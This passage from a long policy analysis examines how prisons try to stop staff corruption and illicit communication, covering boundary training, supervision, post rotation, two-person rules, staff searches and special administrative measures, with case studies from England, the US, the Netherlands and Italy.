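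A proper trial would still struggle to detect an effect, because proven violations are rare. In 2024/25, the prison service in England and Wales penalised about 10 in 10,000 officers for relationships with prisoners. If it trained a randomly chosen half of its roughly 23,800 officers, and this halved their rate, there would be about 12 penalties among the untrained officers and six among the trained ones after a year. Even if training had no effect, chance would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in four. The service would have to follow every officer for about four years to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard.

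In practice the trial would need to be even larger. Trained officers talk to untrained ones, so the service would have to train whole prisons and compare them with untrained prisons. Many officers would also leave before the trial ended. Ramzan and colleagues note that high turnover erodes whatever training achieves, because replacements lack the same knowledge.

Training can also bring more violations to light, so the official count may rise even if a course works.

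A more practical trial would count small breaches, which are much more common than serious violations. A prison service could introduce a course at different prisons at different times and record each unlogged call or accepted gift that came to light, along with who first reported it. If the training worked, staff should disclose a larger share of these breaches themselves. The trial would show whether staff were reporting breaches before prisoners could use them as leverage, though it wouldn't prove that serious violations had fallen.

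England and Wales may soon be able to run such a trial. Russell Webster, who writes a blog on drugs and crime, reports that the minister Lord Timpson has promised longer and more structured officer training with "strong ethical foundations". The prison service would have to introduce the training in stages.

### Spotting tactics or admitting small breaches

Lists of tactics are most useful to employees who don't realise what is happening. Frow-Jones gives the example of an inexperienced officer who responds to a prisoner's compliments without suspecting a motive. But naivety explained only a small share of the cases in the Texas personnel files. A lovesick employee may know the tactics well but believe that her prisoner is different, and a predatory employee is not in danger of being manipulated. Denise Prell, who began a relationship with a prisoner in Mitchell's old workplace, almost certainly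 knew Mitchell's story.

The signs are also ambiguous, so an officer who takes the list literally will suspect nearly everyone, and after enough false alarms she may stop using it.

Training staff to admit small breaches early demands less judgement from them than training them to recognise manipulation. An officer who has allowed an unlogged phone call can remove the prisoner's leverage by telling someone about the call, even if she hasn't worked out whether the prisoner is grooming her. Under Skills for Health's *Make and maintain personal and professional boundaries with individuals in a secure setting*, a British standard for staff in secure mental health settings, staff who think they might have exceeded a boundary should debrief with a member of their team "without delay".

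Staff will report wrongdoing only if they trust the response. HMPPS says in its counter-corruption policy that it wants to deal with wrongdoing sensitively and fairly before it grows into corruption. Yet in Frow-Jones's survey of staff at two English prisons, 56.5% thought the counter-corruption training was thorough, while only 41.5% expected protection if they reported wrongdoing.

John, one of her interviewees, imagined posting something for a prisoner without sending it past the censors, then realising two days later that this was a mistake. He said that as a wing officer he wouldn't have felt comfortable telling his manager. Staff like him feared discipline, or that colleagues and managers would think they couldn't do the job.

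A course could have officers practise saying "I let him make a call yesterday and didn't log it", and have managers practise answering. But staff will learn more from what happens to the first officer who says this at their prison than from the course. The case for teaching officers to disclose lapses early rests on professional opinion and on reasoning about the leverage a hidden lapse gives an inmate. None of the evaluations compared teaching early disclosure with teaching people to spot tactics.

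Staff's stated intentions are also a poor substitute for observing their behavior. Almost all of Frow-Jones's respondents said they would file an intelligence report about wrongdoing, but she cites a police study by Rothwell and Baldwin (2007) that found that a duty to report misconduct made officers more willing to say they would report it but did not make them report it more often.

### Supervision as psychiatrists use it

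Psychiatrists, too, rely on more than a single course. In clinical supervision, a clinician regularly discusses patients, and her own reactions to them, with a more experienced colleague. Psychiatrists call these reactions countertransference and regard them as a normal part of the work. A nurse who looks forward to seeing one patient can mention it before she has broken any rule. Her supervisor may also notice a pattern she has missed, such as talking about the same man three months in a row.

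Skills for Health expects staff in secure settings to understand their own feelings, know how to use supervision, and know the findings of inquiries into places where boundaries failed. *We deal here with grey*, a study of a forensic in-patient service, describes how this learning can work. Staff make daily decisions about boundaries, reflect on them with colleagues and supervisors, and adjust their views before the next decision. The study offers a theory of how staff learn but does not test whether supervision prevents violations.

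Cooke and colleagues suggest adapting psychiatric training to prisons, including supervision, case discussions and feedback from several coworkers. Staff would still need some plain instruction first, because people are unlikely to raise conduct with a supervisor if they see nothing wrong with it. In an older survey that Cooke and colleagues cite, 21% of medical students did not think sexual contact with a patient was inappropriate.

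The evidence that supervision works is weak. Psychiatrists have supervision, and some still violate boundaries, often enough that researchers have classified the offenders. Cooke and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which psychological services staff accounted for only 2.3% of the allegations of sexual abuse and misconduct in US federal prisons, but that share may be low because they were a very small part of the workforce.

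Prisons in England and Wales already have something similar in the "on-side" meeting, which Kerr and colleagues describe. A regional corruption-prevention manager meets a new employee alone, between six weeks and three months after she starts, and asks how she is getting on with prisoners and whether she has seen any manipulation. Staff thought this was a good way to deal with concerns early, but senior staff said the meetings weren't happening consistently.

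Other meetings are for employees who appear, from intelligence, to be vulnerable or already behaving suspiciously. Some staff said these meetings often came too late, because a colleague first had to notice something and report it. Being asked to attend could also feel like an accusation. Regular supervision for everyone would avoid both problems.

Supervision would be harder to arrange in a prison than in a clinic, because officers have little chance to talk to anyone outside the prison. Staff told Kerr and colleagues that it helped to have these conversations with an outsider, because talking to a local manager could strain a working relationship. The supervisor should therefore not decide on promotions, and officers should know in advance which admissions she must pass on.

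Supervision takes a moderate amount of staff time. If each of 300 officers had 45 minutes of it a month, the officers and supervisors together would spend 450 hours a month, equivalent to about three full-time jobs. A prison that is already short of staff might well cancel the sessions whenever a wing needed cover.

### The danger of making staff colder

Training staff to look for manipulation could make a prison less safe. Evans and colleagues cite research suggesting that good relationships between staff and prisoners reduce prisoners' misconduct. An officer who hears every friendly remark as the start of a setup will talk less with prisoners and so learn less about debts, threats and weapons, which would weaken dynamic security.

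One of Frow-Jones's respondents complained that counter-corruption trainers treated a fist bump or high five as corrupt rather than as a greeting and a sign of respect. Banning these gestures could backfire. Officers who obey the rule may seem hostile, while those who ignore it commit a small breach every day and may start to take the other rules less seriously. Prisoners could also threaten to report these breaches.

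The usual reply is that clear limits make it easier to be friendly. Hamilton recommends care with explicit limits in the boundary seesaw model, and HMPPS tells staff to maintain boundaries while they build supportive relationships. Suppose an officer knows that he may never carry a letter out of the prison for anyone. When a prisoner asks him to, he can say no, log the request and go back to talking about football. If the rule were vague, he would have to decide whether he trusted the prisoner, and a refusal would be an insult.

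This is a good defence of rules that are few, clear and the same for everyone, but a weaker one of tactics lists, which require officers to judge each prisoner's motives. The debate, though, is mostly between plausible opinions. Evaluations of the corruption awareness session measured whether staff found it useful, but not whether they treated prisoners differently afterwards. Researchers measured compassion six months after the personality-disorder course, and they could do the same after a course on boundaries and ask the prisoners too.

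## Arranging posts and searches so that no employee is trusted alone

Training depends on each officer resisting manipulation herself. Managers can also assume that some officers will give in, and arrange the work so that one compromised employee can't do much harm. They can move staff between posts, require two people for dangerous acts and search everyone who comes in to work. Like a night count done honestly, these controls work even if nobody has noticed the manipulation.

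### Post rotation

Post rotation means moving employees between work stations on a schedule so that none stays long with the same prisoners. A prisoner who is grooming an officer may lose access to her before he gets much from her, and whoever takes over the post is not yet used to how things are done there. Banks make some employees take two consecutive weeks of leave because fraud often comes to light when someone else does the job. If Clinton had moved Gene Palmer off the honor block after one year instead of leaving him there for eight, his successor might well have asked what David Sweat was doing behind the cells.

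US federal prisons draw up new rosters for officers every quarter. Officers say which posts they would prefer, and seniority counts in their favour. In many state prisons, officers bid for a post by seniority and then keep it. This gives them a predictable job with regular days off, which matters a lot to officers with families. But it also lets the longest-serving staff stay for years in the most comfortable posts, which are often among the best-behaved and most trusted prisoners. Officers on a quarterly roster may not move much either if they can keep asking for the same unit.

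Italian law requires specialised units of the prison police to guard mafia prisoners held under 41-bis, the country's strictest prison regime. The main unit, the Gruppo Operativo Mobile, answers to the national prison administration, not to the governor of the prison where its officers work. This separates the guards from local staff, whom a mafia family might know or be able to reach. But specialisation makes rotation harder, because fewer officers are qualified to take over.

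A recent English case shows how an officer can try to get around a separation. In March 2026, the website of the police's regional organised crime units (ROCU) reported that Zoe Oldham, an officer at Risley prison in north-west England, had been sentenced to eight months in prison. Concerns about her and a prisoner first arose in March 2023. According to intelligence, he had become protective of her and had assaulted prisoners who disrespected her. At the end of that month, staff found a phone hidden inside a DVD player in his cell and moved him to a different wing. Investigators later found 1,184 messages between him and a Snapchat account that they attributed to her. She also tried to change her duties to stay near him.

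Moving the prisoner separates him from the officer just as moving the officer does, and it can be quicker to arrange. It may also produce useful evidence, because an officer's request to follow the prisoner to his new location is a stronger warning sign than friendliness. Officers change duties for many innocent reasons, such as childcare, so managers should look for repeated requests that would put an officer near the same prisoner. They will only see this pattern if they control the roster and record every swap. Informal shift trades would also let officers quickly undo a rotation.

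Moving an employee and a prisoner apart may not be enough to end their relationship. When police arrested Oldham at Risley in December 2023, the prisoner was already in another prison, Wymott. Staff there searched his cell the same day and found two phones and drugs.

The main argument against rotation is that it moves officers away from the prisoners they know. Dynamic security depends on officers who know prisoners well enough to notice that a talkative man has gone quiet, or that someone with no money suddenly has new trainers. Officers take months to get to know prisoners this well, and prisoners are unlikely to confide in a stranger who will soon move on. A newcomer is also easier to fool in some ways, because prisoners can falsely tell him that the last officer always allowed something.

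English prisons have moved in the opposite direction with their key worker scheme, which assigns each officer about six prisoners for regular one-to-one conversations. An officer may hear about a planned assault this way, but a manipulative prisoner also gets to talk privately with the same officer every week.

Rotation also gives a manipulative prisoner more officers to choose from. Suppose one officer in 50 would give in to him after a year on his wing. If the same six officers work there all year, there is an 11% chance that at least one will give in (1 − 0.98⁶). If six new officers arrive every quarter, he meets 24 in a year, and the chance rises to 38% if each is as likely to give in during a quarter as during a full year. To keep the chance at 11%, rotation has to cut each officer's risk from 2% to about 0.5%.

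Rotation may well work against slow grooming. Richard Matt seems to have needed up to six months to get Joyce Mitchell from doing her first favours to supplying hacksaw blades. But a prisoner who is good at starting affairs quickly might do better with rotation than without it.

Managers can keep some of the knowledge by staggering the moves. If a wing has 12 officers and replaces one each month, nobody stays longer than a year, but at any time half the team has been there for at least six months. Managers can also rotate some posts faster than others. An officer on a busy wing has colleagues who may notice a change in her, so she can stay longer than a supervisor who spends all day in a workshop with the same few men. Small prisons will struggle to rotate staff, because a prison with one dental nurse has nobody to swap her with.

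Support for rotation in prisons rests on professional opinion and reasoning like this, not on measured outcomes. Rotation makes most sense for isolated posts and for staff who guard a few very capable prisoners. The case for moving ordinary wing officers every few months is much weaker, because the prison is fairly certain to lose knowledge in exchange for an uncertain gain.

### Two-person rules

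A two-person rule forbids an act unless two employees are present or both agree to it. Prisons use such rules when they take dangerous prisoners outside the walls or unlock certain cells, partly to protect officers from assault. English prisons make an exception at night, when a lone officer may carry a cell key in a sealed pouch. If a prisoner is dying, the officer can break the seal and go in without waiting for help, but must explain the broken seal afterward.

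Unannounced visits by supervisors are a cheaper way to have a second person check on staff. US standards under the Prison Rape Elimination Act require these visits on both day and night shifts, and require prisons to forbid staff from warning one another that a supervisor is on the way. A supervisor who comes at ten and two every night is much less useful, because anyone with something to hide can wait until he has gone.

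A week has 168 hours, so a prison needs more than four officers on 40-hour weeks to keep one post filled around the clock, and about five once it allows for leave and sickness. Keeping a second officer there permanently costs about five more salaries. Most prisons can't afford two people everywhere, so they have to require a second person only for the acts that could do the most damage if one person did them alone.

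The jail in Lauderdale County, Alabama, had a sound policy requiring two sworn deputies to accompany prisoners, including on trips to the courthouse. According to CNN's *Alabama corrections officer sold home days before disappearing with inmate*, the jail had stressed this policy after staff found in 2020 that Casey White, a murder suspect, had a makeshift knife and was planning to take a hostage and escape.

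On 29 April 2022, Vicky White, the jail's assistant director of corrections, took the inmate Casey White (no relation) out of the jail without another officer. She was in charge of prisoner transport, and she told the booking officer that the other officers had already left for court and that she was the only one available with a certified firearm. The sheriff, Rick Singleton, called taking him out alone a flagrant violation of policy, but he was sure the booking officer had not questioned it because she was his boss.

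The deputy said she was taking the murder suspect to a mental health evaluation. *Deputy, murder suspect missing after leaving jail against protocol* (Deliso, 2022) reports that there was no such appointment. The two left at about 9:40 a.m., and nobody realised they were missing until 3:30 p.m., when the booking officer said he couldn't reach her by phone. By then her patrol car had been parked for at least four and a half hours at a shopping centre, where she had left another car the night before.

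The manhunt lasted 11 days and ended in Indiana with Vicky White's death. Alabama Today's *Alabama inmate who escaped with jailer help enters plea deal* reports that Casey White later pleaded guilty to escape, and that prosecutors in return dropped a murder charge over her death.

Colleagues described her as a model employee, but other prisoners told investigators afterwards that Casey White had been getting extra food and privileges through her. Taylor told the television station WGNO that probably ten people would have stopped an ordinary officer who tried to leave alone with Casey White. That is a guess, but it fits the sheriff's account of why the booking officer let her leave.

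The jail's rule failed because the person it was meant to restrain could waive it. A better rule would take the decision away from both the booking officer and his boss. The jail could have required two named deputies on the release form and let only the sheriff or his deputy on call approve an exception. Telling junior staff to be braver would be a poor remedy, since a booking officer who refuses his boss will be wrong most of the time and will still have to work for her the next day.

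A call to the courthouse would have revealed there was no appointment. If the courthouse had also been told to expect a prisoner and to ring the jail when he didn't arrive, the pair's head start would have been less than one hour instead of nearly six.

The value of a second person also depends on how independent the two people are. Suppose one officer in 100 would help a prisoner escape. If the two officers on an escort are compromised independently, both will be compromised on one escort in 10,000 (1% × 1%). But if a compromised officer can also persuade an honest partner to help one time in ten, both will be compromised on about one escort in 1,000 (1% × 10%). If either officer might be the one who starts, the risk roughly doubles to one in 500. This is still much lower than the risk of sending one officer alone, but about 20 times the risk with independent officers.

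The one in ten is an invented figure, and a prison can influence the real one by how it chooses the pairs. An officer who may pick her own partner can approach several colleagues. If she asks ten, and each independently has a one in ten chance of agreeing, there is a 65% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.9¹⁰), though anyone who refuses may report her. If someone else assigns her partner shortly before the escort leaves, she has to persuade that one person in little time. Two officers who always work together have months to persuade each other, and a junior officer may go along with a senior one without being persuaded.

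Two employees' failures can be closely linked, as they were at Buckley Hall, a prison in Greater Manchester. In August 2026, a judge sentenced officers Jai Gascoyne and Elle Walton to 16 and 13 months in prison for relationships with two brothers held there, Dil and Haq Nawaz. The women called themselves "Mrs N" in messages to each other, according to the Regional Organised Crime Unit. On Valentine's Day 2024, Walton told Gascoyne that Haq had asked her to be his girlfriend. Each officer knew what the other was doing, and a detective said they had worked together to hide it.

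Managers would have learned nothing by asking either woman to watch the other, because each had a strong reason to protect the other. The two relationships were connected, since two brothers had approached two colleagues who were already friends or became friends over the secret. Both women had been through training on corruption prevention and conditioning. Gascoyne spent more than 159 hours on calls with Dil Nawaz in about seven weeks, or over three hours a day, but a dog at the gate exposed them.

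The evidence for two-person rules consists of cases like these and reasoning about them. The Alabama escape shows what one official could do when nobody applied the rule, but it can't show how often the rule works when staff apply it. A prison should therefore not put much trust in a calculation that puts the risk very low, because the result depends mostly on how well two people can keep each other's secrets.

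### Searching staff at the gate

Staff searches range from a walk through a metal detector to X-rays of bags, pat-downs and drug dogs. A search works if it finds the phone or the drugs, or discourages an employee from carrying them, even if it doesn't reveal who is in a relationship with whom.

Most American prisons say they search their staff. *Contraband and Interdiction Modalities Used in Correctional Facilities* (Peterson, Kim and Shukla, 2024) reports survey answers from 301 prisons in six states about their practices in 2018. About 85% said they used random pat searches on security staff, 75% said they used metal detectors, and only 6% said they used whole-body scanners.

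The same survey asked how contraband got in. About 72% of the prisons rated security staff as a problem to some degree, compared with 50% for items thrown or flown over the fence, though only 6% called staff a big problem.

| Way in | Somewhat of a problem | A big problem |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff | 65% | 6% |
| Other staff | 58% | 8% |
| Visitors | 50% | 38% |
| Letters and packages | 56% | 22% |
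| Thrown or flown over the fence | 24% | 26% |

These are the perceptions of officials rating their own colleagues, which may be why so few chose the stronger answer. The survey also can't show whether searches work. Prisons with more kinds of countermeasure found more contraband, but Peterson and colleagues point out that this may be because prisons with bigger problems adopt more countermeasures.

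A prison may also have a search policy and hardly use it. The US Justice Department inspector general's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons' Contraband Interdiction Efforts* (2016) found that 109 federal prisons held 434 sessions of random staff pat searches between January and September 2014, or about four per prison. These sessions covered 0.49% of shifts. Three high-security prisons held only one session each.

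The sessions also lasted only 38 minutes on average. A proper pat search takes about two minutes, so one searcher could search about 19 people in that time. Only 8% of the sessions with a recorded time took place on the evening shift, so a smuggler who could choose her hours could have avoided most of them by working evenings.

Managers told the inspectors that they had not recovered any contraband through random pat searches alone. This is weak evidence that the searches were useless, because there were too few of them to expect many catches. A search that finds nothing may also have deterred someone. Officials at five of the seven prisons that DOJ OIG sampled believed that searches had this effect, as did officials in Florida, Georgia, New York and Texas, though these are the opinions of people who run searches.

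Florida required its prisons to search at least a quarter of their officers at random each month. The search rate makes a difference when, for example, an officer who works 20 shifts a month carries in contraband once a week for a year.

| How often the prison searches | Chance of a search on any one shift | Chance of a search on at least one of 52 smuggling trips |
|---|---|---|
| Federal prisons, 2014 | under 0.5% | under 23% |
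| Florida's minimum | about 1.4% | about 53% |
| One employee in 20 every day | 5% | 93% |

The federal figures are upper limits, because they treat everyone on a shift as searched whenever a session took place. The table also assumes that the searchers find what the officer is carrying, and that she can't see them from the car park and turn back. Still, searching a small share of staff every day looks far better than an occasional big operation, at least against someone who smuggles regularly. Daily searches would do much less against an employee who plans to bring in one hacksaw blade.

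Federal policy let staff take an item that set off the detector back to their car, unless that would endanger the prison, and did not track people who did this repeatedly. The rule allows for an officer who has forgotten a penknife, but it also lets a smuggler test the equipment without penalty. One captain told the inspectors that it took away the policy's "teeth". Logging each return would prevent most of this testing while still allowing for most honest mistakes.

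Staff have reasonable objections to random searches. Union officials told DOJ OIG that only a small percentage of employees broke the law, and that random searches exposed the rest to harassment and intimidation by managers. They were right that few had been caught, since investigators had substantiated contraband cases against 134 of about 40,000 federal prison employees over two years. The union wanted searches only on reasonable suspicion. That would spare honest staff, but it would have missed Vicky White, whom colleagues trusted completely. It would also mean that every search implied the employee was suspected of wrongdoing.

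The dispute was one reason the federal policy took so long. The inspectors first recommended searching staff in 2003. The Bureau of Prisons told them in 2006 that it expected to search 5% of staff on each shift at least once a month, but it never did so. It adopted a policy with no minimum in 2013, suspended it in 2015 when the union won a challenge, and reinstated it in 2016. The bureau issued a new policy in October 2024, after which the inspectors closed their 2016 recommendation for uniform guidelines on random pat searches (DOJ OIG, 2025).

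Even routine checks can lapse. In a separate investigation, DOJ OIG reviewed video from a federal prison and saw that night-shift staff could walk around the metal detector. Officers at Dannemora had similarly let employees through without searching their bags.

### What England's £100 million bought

England's Security Investment Programme, announced in August 2019, is the largest recent attempt to make searching routine. Between December 2020 and March 2022, 42 closed men's prisons got a full package of gate security, including walk-through metal detectors, hand-held wands, drug dogs and extra staff, and seven more got a reduced version. The programme also paid for body scanners for prisoners, equipment to test their post for drugs, and work against staff corruption.

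For the 2024 evaluations of the programme, Kerr and colleagues interviewed 183 people, including 31 prisoners, at 12 prisons between May 2022 and February 2023. They also surveyed staff. Ramzan and colleagues combined this evidence with prison records and the views of prison intelligence analysts. They had no comparison prisons, partly because the government had introduced the programme too fast to pilot it.

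Some staff and prisoners said the gate searches stopped contraband and deterred people from bringing it in when prisons used them consistently, but many prisons did not. In their own returns, some reported using the new searches all the time and others reported never using them. The programme had paid for extra gate staff, but managers were free to move them elsewhere when a wing was short of staff, and did. Operational support staff, who do much of the gate work, were also increasingly new to the job. In March 2023, 42% had been in the job for less than two years, up from 27% three years earlier.

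X-ray machines for bags also arrived late, so staff searched bags by hand, which was slower and possibly less thorough. Metal detectors do not detect drugs, and staff told Kerr and colleagues that drugs were easy to hide. Trainers had taught staff how to operate the equipment but not how to handle someone who refused a search, even though that person may be their own manager.

Staff, prisoners and the analysts thought less contraband was coming in through the gate and reception. Ramzan and colleagues thought the pandemic was probably a bigger cause than the programme, because fewer people were entering prisons. These before-and-after impressions therefore don't measure the programme's effect. Only the scanning of prisoners produced a useful count. By March 2024, operators had done almost 520,000 body scans and seen a possible hidden object in more than 53,000. Nobody has a comparable figure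 for staff.

Closing one smuggling route can make another more profitable. If visitors can no longer bring in phones, a phone is worth more inside, and an officer willing to carry one can charge more. The intelligence analysts said that the financial incentive for staff grew when other routes closed. Some staff thought instead that prisoners would ask them less often if they knew a search was likely. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether the prison searches its staff as carefully as its visitors, since strict searches of visitors alone give prisoners a reason to recruit staff.

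Prisoners and their friends can send contraband over the fence instead of relying on staff. Staff reported more drones and thrown packages, but they disagreed about whether the searches or the pandemic had caused the increase.

According to a minister's answer from November 2025 (Richards, 2025, *Prisons*), 54 high-risk sites now have metal detectors and X-ray baggage scanners at the gate for routine searches of officers, and prisons can also give staff random rub-down searches.

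A routine search at Buckley Hall exposed two relationships that it wasn't designed to find. On 28 March 2024, a drugs dog reacted to Gascoyne as she arrived for work. Officers noticed her necklace with the letter D on it, and in her car they found a ring and a card addressed to Dil Nawaz, with his prison number. Her phone then led them to Walton. The police account mentions no drugs, and Gascoyne had written that the prison could do nothing because it wasn't as if she was bringing drugs in. The discovery was partly luck. A year earlier, staff at Risley had searched Zoe Oldham on her way in and found nothing, although she looked nervous.

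### Help that no search can find

On 16 May 2025, ten prisoners escaped from the Orleans Justice Center, the jail in New Orleans, through a hole behind a toilet. Investigators soon arrested a maintenance worker. According to L'Observateur's *New Orleans jail employee arrested for allegedly helping 10 inmates escape* (2025), the state attorney general's office said he had admitted turning off the water to a cell because one of the escapees asked him to, and that he had not reported the request.

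The worker told investigators that one of the prisoners had threatened him, and his lawyer argued that the prisoners had used him (CBS News, *New Orleans jail maintenance worker arrested in escape*). In October 2026, he was sentenced to 2½ years after pleading guilty to helping clear the way for the escape (Williams, 2026, *New Orleans jail worker sentenced for helping 10 inmates escape through toilet*).

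Even the most thorough search at the gate would not have stopped the maintenance worker, because he didn't need to bring anything in. He had access to the plumbing and a reason to be near the cell, and turning off some water would look like part of his job. Rotation might have helped if the prisoners had cultivated him for a long time, but prisoners can threaten someone into helping within a day.

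A two-person rule would fit this case better, and it need not require a second plumber. The jail could have required a control-room officer to log the request and send someone to look at the toilet before maintenance staff shut off a cell's water. The worker could then have truthfully told the prisoner that he couldn't shut off the water alone. He would also have needed a safe way to report the threat, because a prisoner who can frighten one employee into turning a valve may be able to frighten the second one too.

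## Limiting whom a high-risk prisoner can communicate with

A message can do as much damage as a smuggled hacksaw blade, and a search at the gate can't find one that someone has memorised. For the head of a gang or a terrorist group, sending an order to people outside may matter more than escaping. Governments therefore limit whom a small number of prisoners may write to, call and meet. The strictest limits in US federal custody are special administrative measures (SAMs).

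### How special administrative measures work

Section 501.3 of *28 C.F.R. Part 501* sets the rules for cases involving violence and terrorism. The Attorney General, or an agency head acting at the Attorney General's direction, must first notify the Bureau of Prisons in writing of a "substantial risk" that a prisoner's communications or contacts could lead to death or serious injury. The bureau's director may then authorise the warden to impose restrictions. A judge doesn't have to approve the finding of risk, and because it concerns what might happen, officials don't have to show that the prisoner has already misused a letter or a call.

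A first order lasts up to 120 days, or up to a year if the Attorney General approves. Officials can then renew it any number of times, for up to a year each time, if they find that the risk continues. In practice the FBI and prosecutors usually make the request, and a senior official in the Justice Department's Criminal Division can approve the renewals.

The regulation covers mail, visits, phone calls, interviews with journalists and separate housing, and each order sets the specific limits. The table shows typical limits, mostly those at ADX Florence in Colorado, the most secure federal prison. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General describes them in two reports, *The Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Monitoring of Mail for High-Risk Inmates* (2006) and *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Monitoring of Inmate Communications* (2020).

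| Channel | Usual limit | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | Two to four 15-minute calls a month, booked two weeks ahead | FBI listens live, then to the recording |
| Outgoing letters | Three double-sided sheets a week | FBI reads them before they go |
| Incoming letters | No limit on number | FBI reads them first |
| Visits | One adult from the immediate family, with no physical contact | FBI listens live |
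| Talk between cells | Varies | Microphones allowed |
| Lawyers | Allowed | None without a separate order |

The separate order for lawyers dates from October 2001, when the Bureau of Prisons amended the rules through *National Security; Prevention of Acts of Violence and Terrorism* (2001). The Attorney General can order monitoring if there is reasonable suspicion that a particular prisoner may use his lawyers or their assistants to further terrorism. The bureau must first warn both the prisoner and the lawyers, unless a court has authorised secret monitoring. A team not involved in the investigation carries out the monitoring. It may not keep properly privileged material, and it needs a federal judge's approval to disclose anything else, unless the team's leader decides that violence is imminent.

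At the inspectors' latest count, in May 2018, federal prisons held 27 terrorist prisoners under FBI-sponsored SAMs, and other facilities held three more. The total number of prisoners under SAMs was probably higher, because this count leaves out those whose SAMs other agencies had requested. In May 2006 the bureau had 34 prisoners of all kinds under SAMs.

### Lawyers as messengers

Lynne Stewart, a New York defence lawyer, represented Omar Abdel Rahman, an Egyptian cleric serving a life sentence for plotting to bomb New York landmarks. He was under SAMs, and Stewart had signed a promise to obey them and not to carry messages between him and third parties, including the press. In May 2000 she visited him with an interpreter. While Abdel Rahman and the interpreter spoke in Arabic about messages from his followers, she made irrelevant remarks in English so that the guards would think the visit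 was a legal consultation. The next month she told a Reuters reporter in Cairo that Abdel Rahman no longer supported the ceasefire his followers had been keeping in Egypt.

A jury convicted her in 2005. The judge first sentenced her to 28 months in prison, then raised the sentence to ten years after an appeals court sent the case back to him. He had found no evidence that the statement led to anyone's injury.

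The FBI had secretly recorded the visits, with a court's permission, more than a year before the 2001 rule on lawyers. This weakens the case that the government needed the rule. Officials could reply that a warning may prevent a message from being passed, whereas a secret recording mostly helps to punish the messenger afterwards. Neither Stewart's written promise nor the guards watching her stopped the message from getting out.

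The drug trafficker Ridouan Taghi could contact only his lawyers from his high-security prison in Vught, the Netherlands, according to NL Times' *Top defense attorney Inez Weski ordered to remain in jail* (2023). On 21 May 2026, a Rotterdam court convicted one of them, Inez Weski, of taking part in his criminal organisation. DutchNews.nl's *Court convicts Taghi lawyer but does not send her back to jail* (2026) reports that the court found she carried messages to and from Taghi, including a ledger of drug shipments, payments and debts. She used encrypted phones at first, and switched to USB sticks after police infiltrated the phone network.

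The evidence included 8,000 encrypted messages between Weski and Taghi's son, according to NL Times' *Lawyer Weski convicted of joining Taghi's criminal organization; No further jail time* (2026). Prosecutors asked for four and a half years in prison. The court sentenced her to the 42 days she had already served, partly because of her poor health and the end of her career, and partly because the authorities had breached her clients' confidentiality. She denied the charges.

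Taghi had help from his family, who had been pressing her since late 2019, according to the Dutch legal news site Advocatie, which cited the newspaper Het Parool's reporting on case documents. Shortly before she visited Taghi in January 2020, his son asked someone to get her to switch on her phone and to find out what his father wanted him to do. Prosecutors believed she eventually gave in.

A court had already jailed Taghi's nephew and former lawyer, Youssef T., for similar offences. In April 2025 police arrested a third Taghi lawyer, Vito Shukrula, on suspicion of leaking information. Choosing a nephew was risky, and Shukrula's arrest does not prove his guilt, but replacing the lawyer was clearly not a reliable remedy. Each new lawyer had the same client, dealt with the same family and had the same access. When a prison closes every other channel, everyone who wants to reach the prisoner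 has a reason to persuade or pressure the people who can still communicate with him.

### Letters and calls that nobody checked

Three men convicted of bombing the World Trade Center in 1993 wrote about 90 letters from ADX Florence to Islamic extremists between 2002 and 2004. Some went to members of a Spanish terror cell. The alleged leader of a plot to blow up a court building in Madrid had one of the letters, and a man accused of recruiting suicide attackers used some in his recruiting.

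None of the three was under SAMs at the time. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that staff at Florence learned that terrorist prisoners were writing to extremists in Spanish prisons, but didn't understand what this might mean and never told the FBI. An employee had written to his warden in 2003 that Arabic letters and calls were going unmonitored and had suggested sending them to three colleagues who spoke Arabic, but he got no reply.

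The Spanish authorities told the FBI about the letters in August 2004. The Justice Department drafted SAMs for the three men in March 2005, the month the story reached the news. The inspectors thought that better sharing of information could have shown earlier that the men needed SAMs.

SAMs would have cut the number of letters and sent the rest to the FBI, but the FBI was short of Arabic translators too. It was supposed to translate SAMs prisoners' mail within 60 days, yet staff in at least three prisons waited six to 18 months. In one case an FBI agent told prison staff to release the mail untranslated.

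Phone monitoring was just as patchy. Prisons kept alert lists of prisoners whose calls staff were supposed to listen to live if possible. In August 2005, staff at the federal jail in Manhattan, which had lost two of its three telephone monitors, checked three of 1,385 such calls.

The inspectors also found a drawback to rotating posts. At one prison, an experienced telephone monitor lost the post for three months to a colleague who outbid him. The newcomer monitored about half as much and wrote no misconduct reports. In his first month back, the experienced monitor covered every call by the listed prisoners and wrote eight reports. This is only one case, but a monitor has to know how a prisoner normally talks before he can notice something odd, so telephone monitoring is a poor post to rotate every quarter.

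Monitoring improved after the inspectors' visits. Of eight prisons that had fallen well short on alert calls, six did much better over the following months, and three of those reached 100%. This before-and-after comparison covers only how many calls staff checked, so it can't show whether the checks prevented any crimes.

In 2018 the FBI still couldn't connect directly to a live call from Florence. To let the FBI listen, prison staff either put a speakerphone next to a computer's speakers or taped two telephone handsets together. One official said the problem had lasted more than eight years. In New York, the inspectors observed a SAMs call on which the FBI's only listener was a translator in Florida, who told them he could hardly hear anything.

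The poor sound was frustrating because SAMs had removed the usual obstacle to monitoring, which is the number of calls. If all 27 prisoners had made four 15-minute calls each month, the FBI would have had 27 hours of conversation a month to follow, less than one person's working week. All federal prisoners together made more than 39 million recorded calls in fiscal year 2005. Prisoners have since gained email, and the 2020 audit found more than 7,000 messages that nobody had monitored. A recommendation to stop delivering email automatically to high-risk prisoners was still open in February 2024, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General.

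Some channels are easy to overlook. Ahmad Khan Rahimi, who set off bombs in New York and New Jersey in 2016, received the prosecution's evidence on a laptop and hard drives so that he could prepare his defence. The evidence included jihadist recruiting videos, and he shared more than 20 of them with other prisoners in the jail. The jail let defendants in different cases study their evidence in the same room. Officials later put him under special administrative measures (SAMs).

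Even perfect monitoring may not stop an important message, because the message can be very short. Abdel Rahman's followers needed only one sentence to learn that he had turned against the ceasefire. If two people agreed on a code before the arrest, a remark about an aunt's health could convey an order without alerting an attentive listener who heard every word.

### Italy's 41-bis regime

Italy applies similar restrictions to far more people, over 700 in recent years. Article 41-bis of its prison law lets the justice minister suspend the ordinary rules for prisoners who might keep in touch with a mafia or terrorist organisation. Italy extended the article to mafia prisoners in 1992, the year Cosa Nostra killed the anti-mafia judges Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino. Since 2009 an order has lasted four years, and the minister can renew it for two years at a time.

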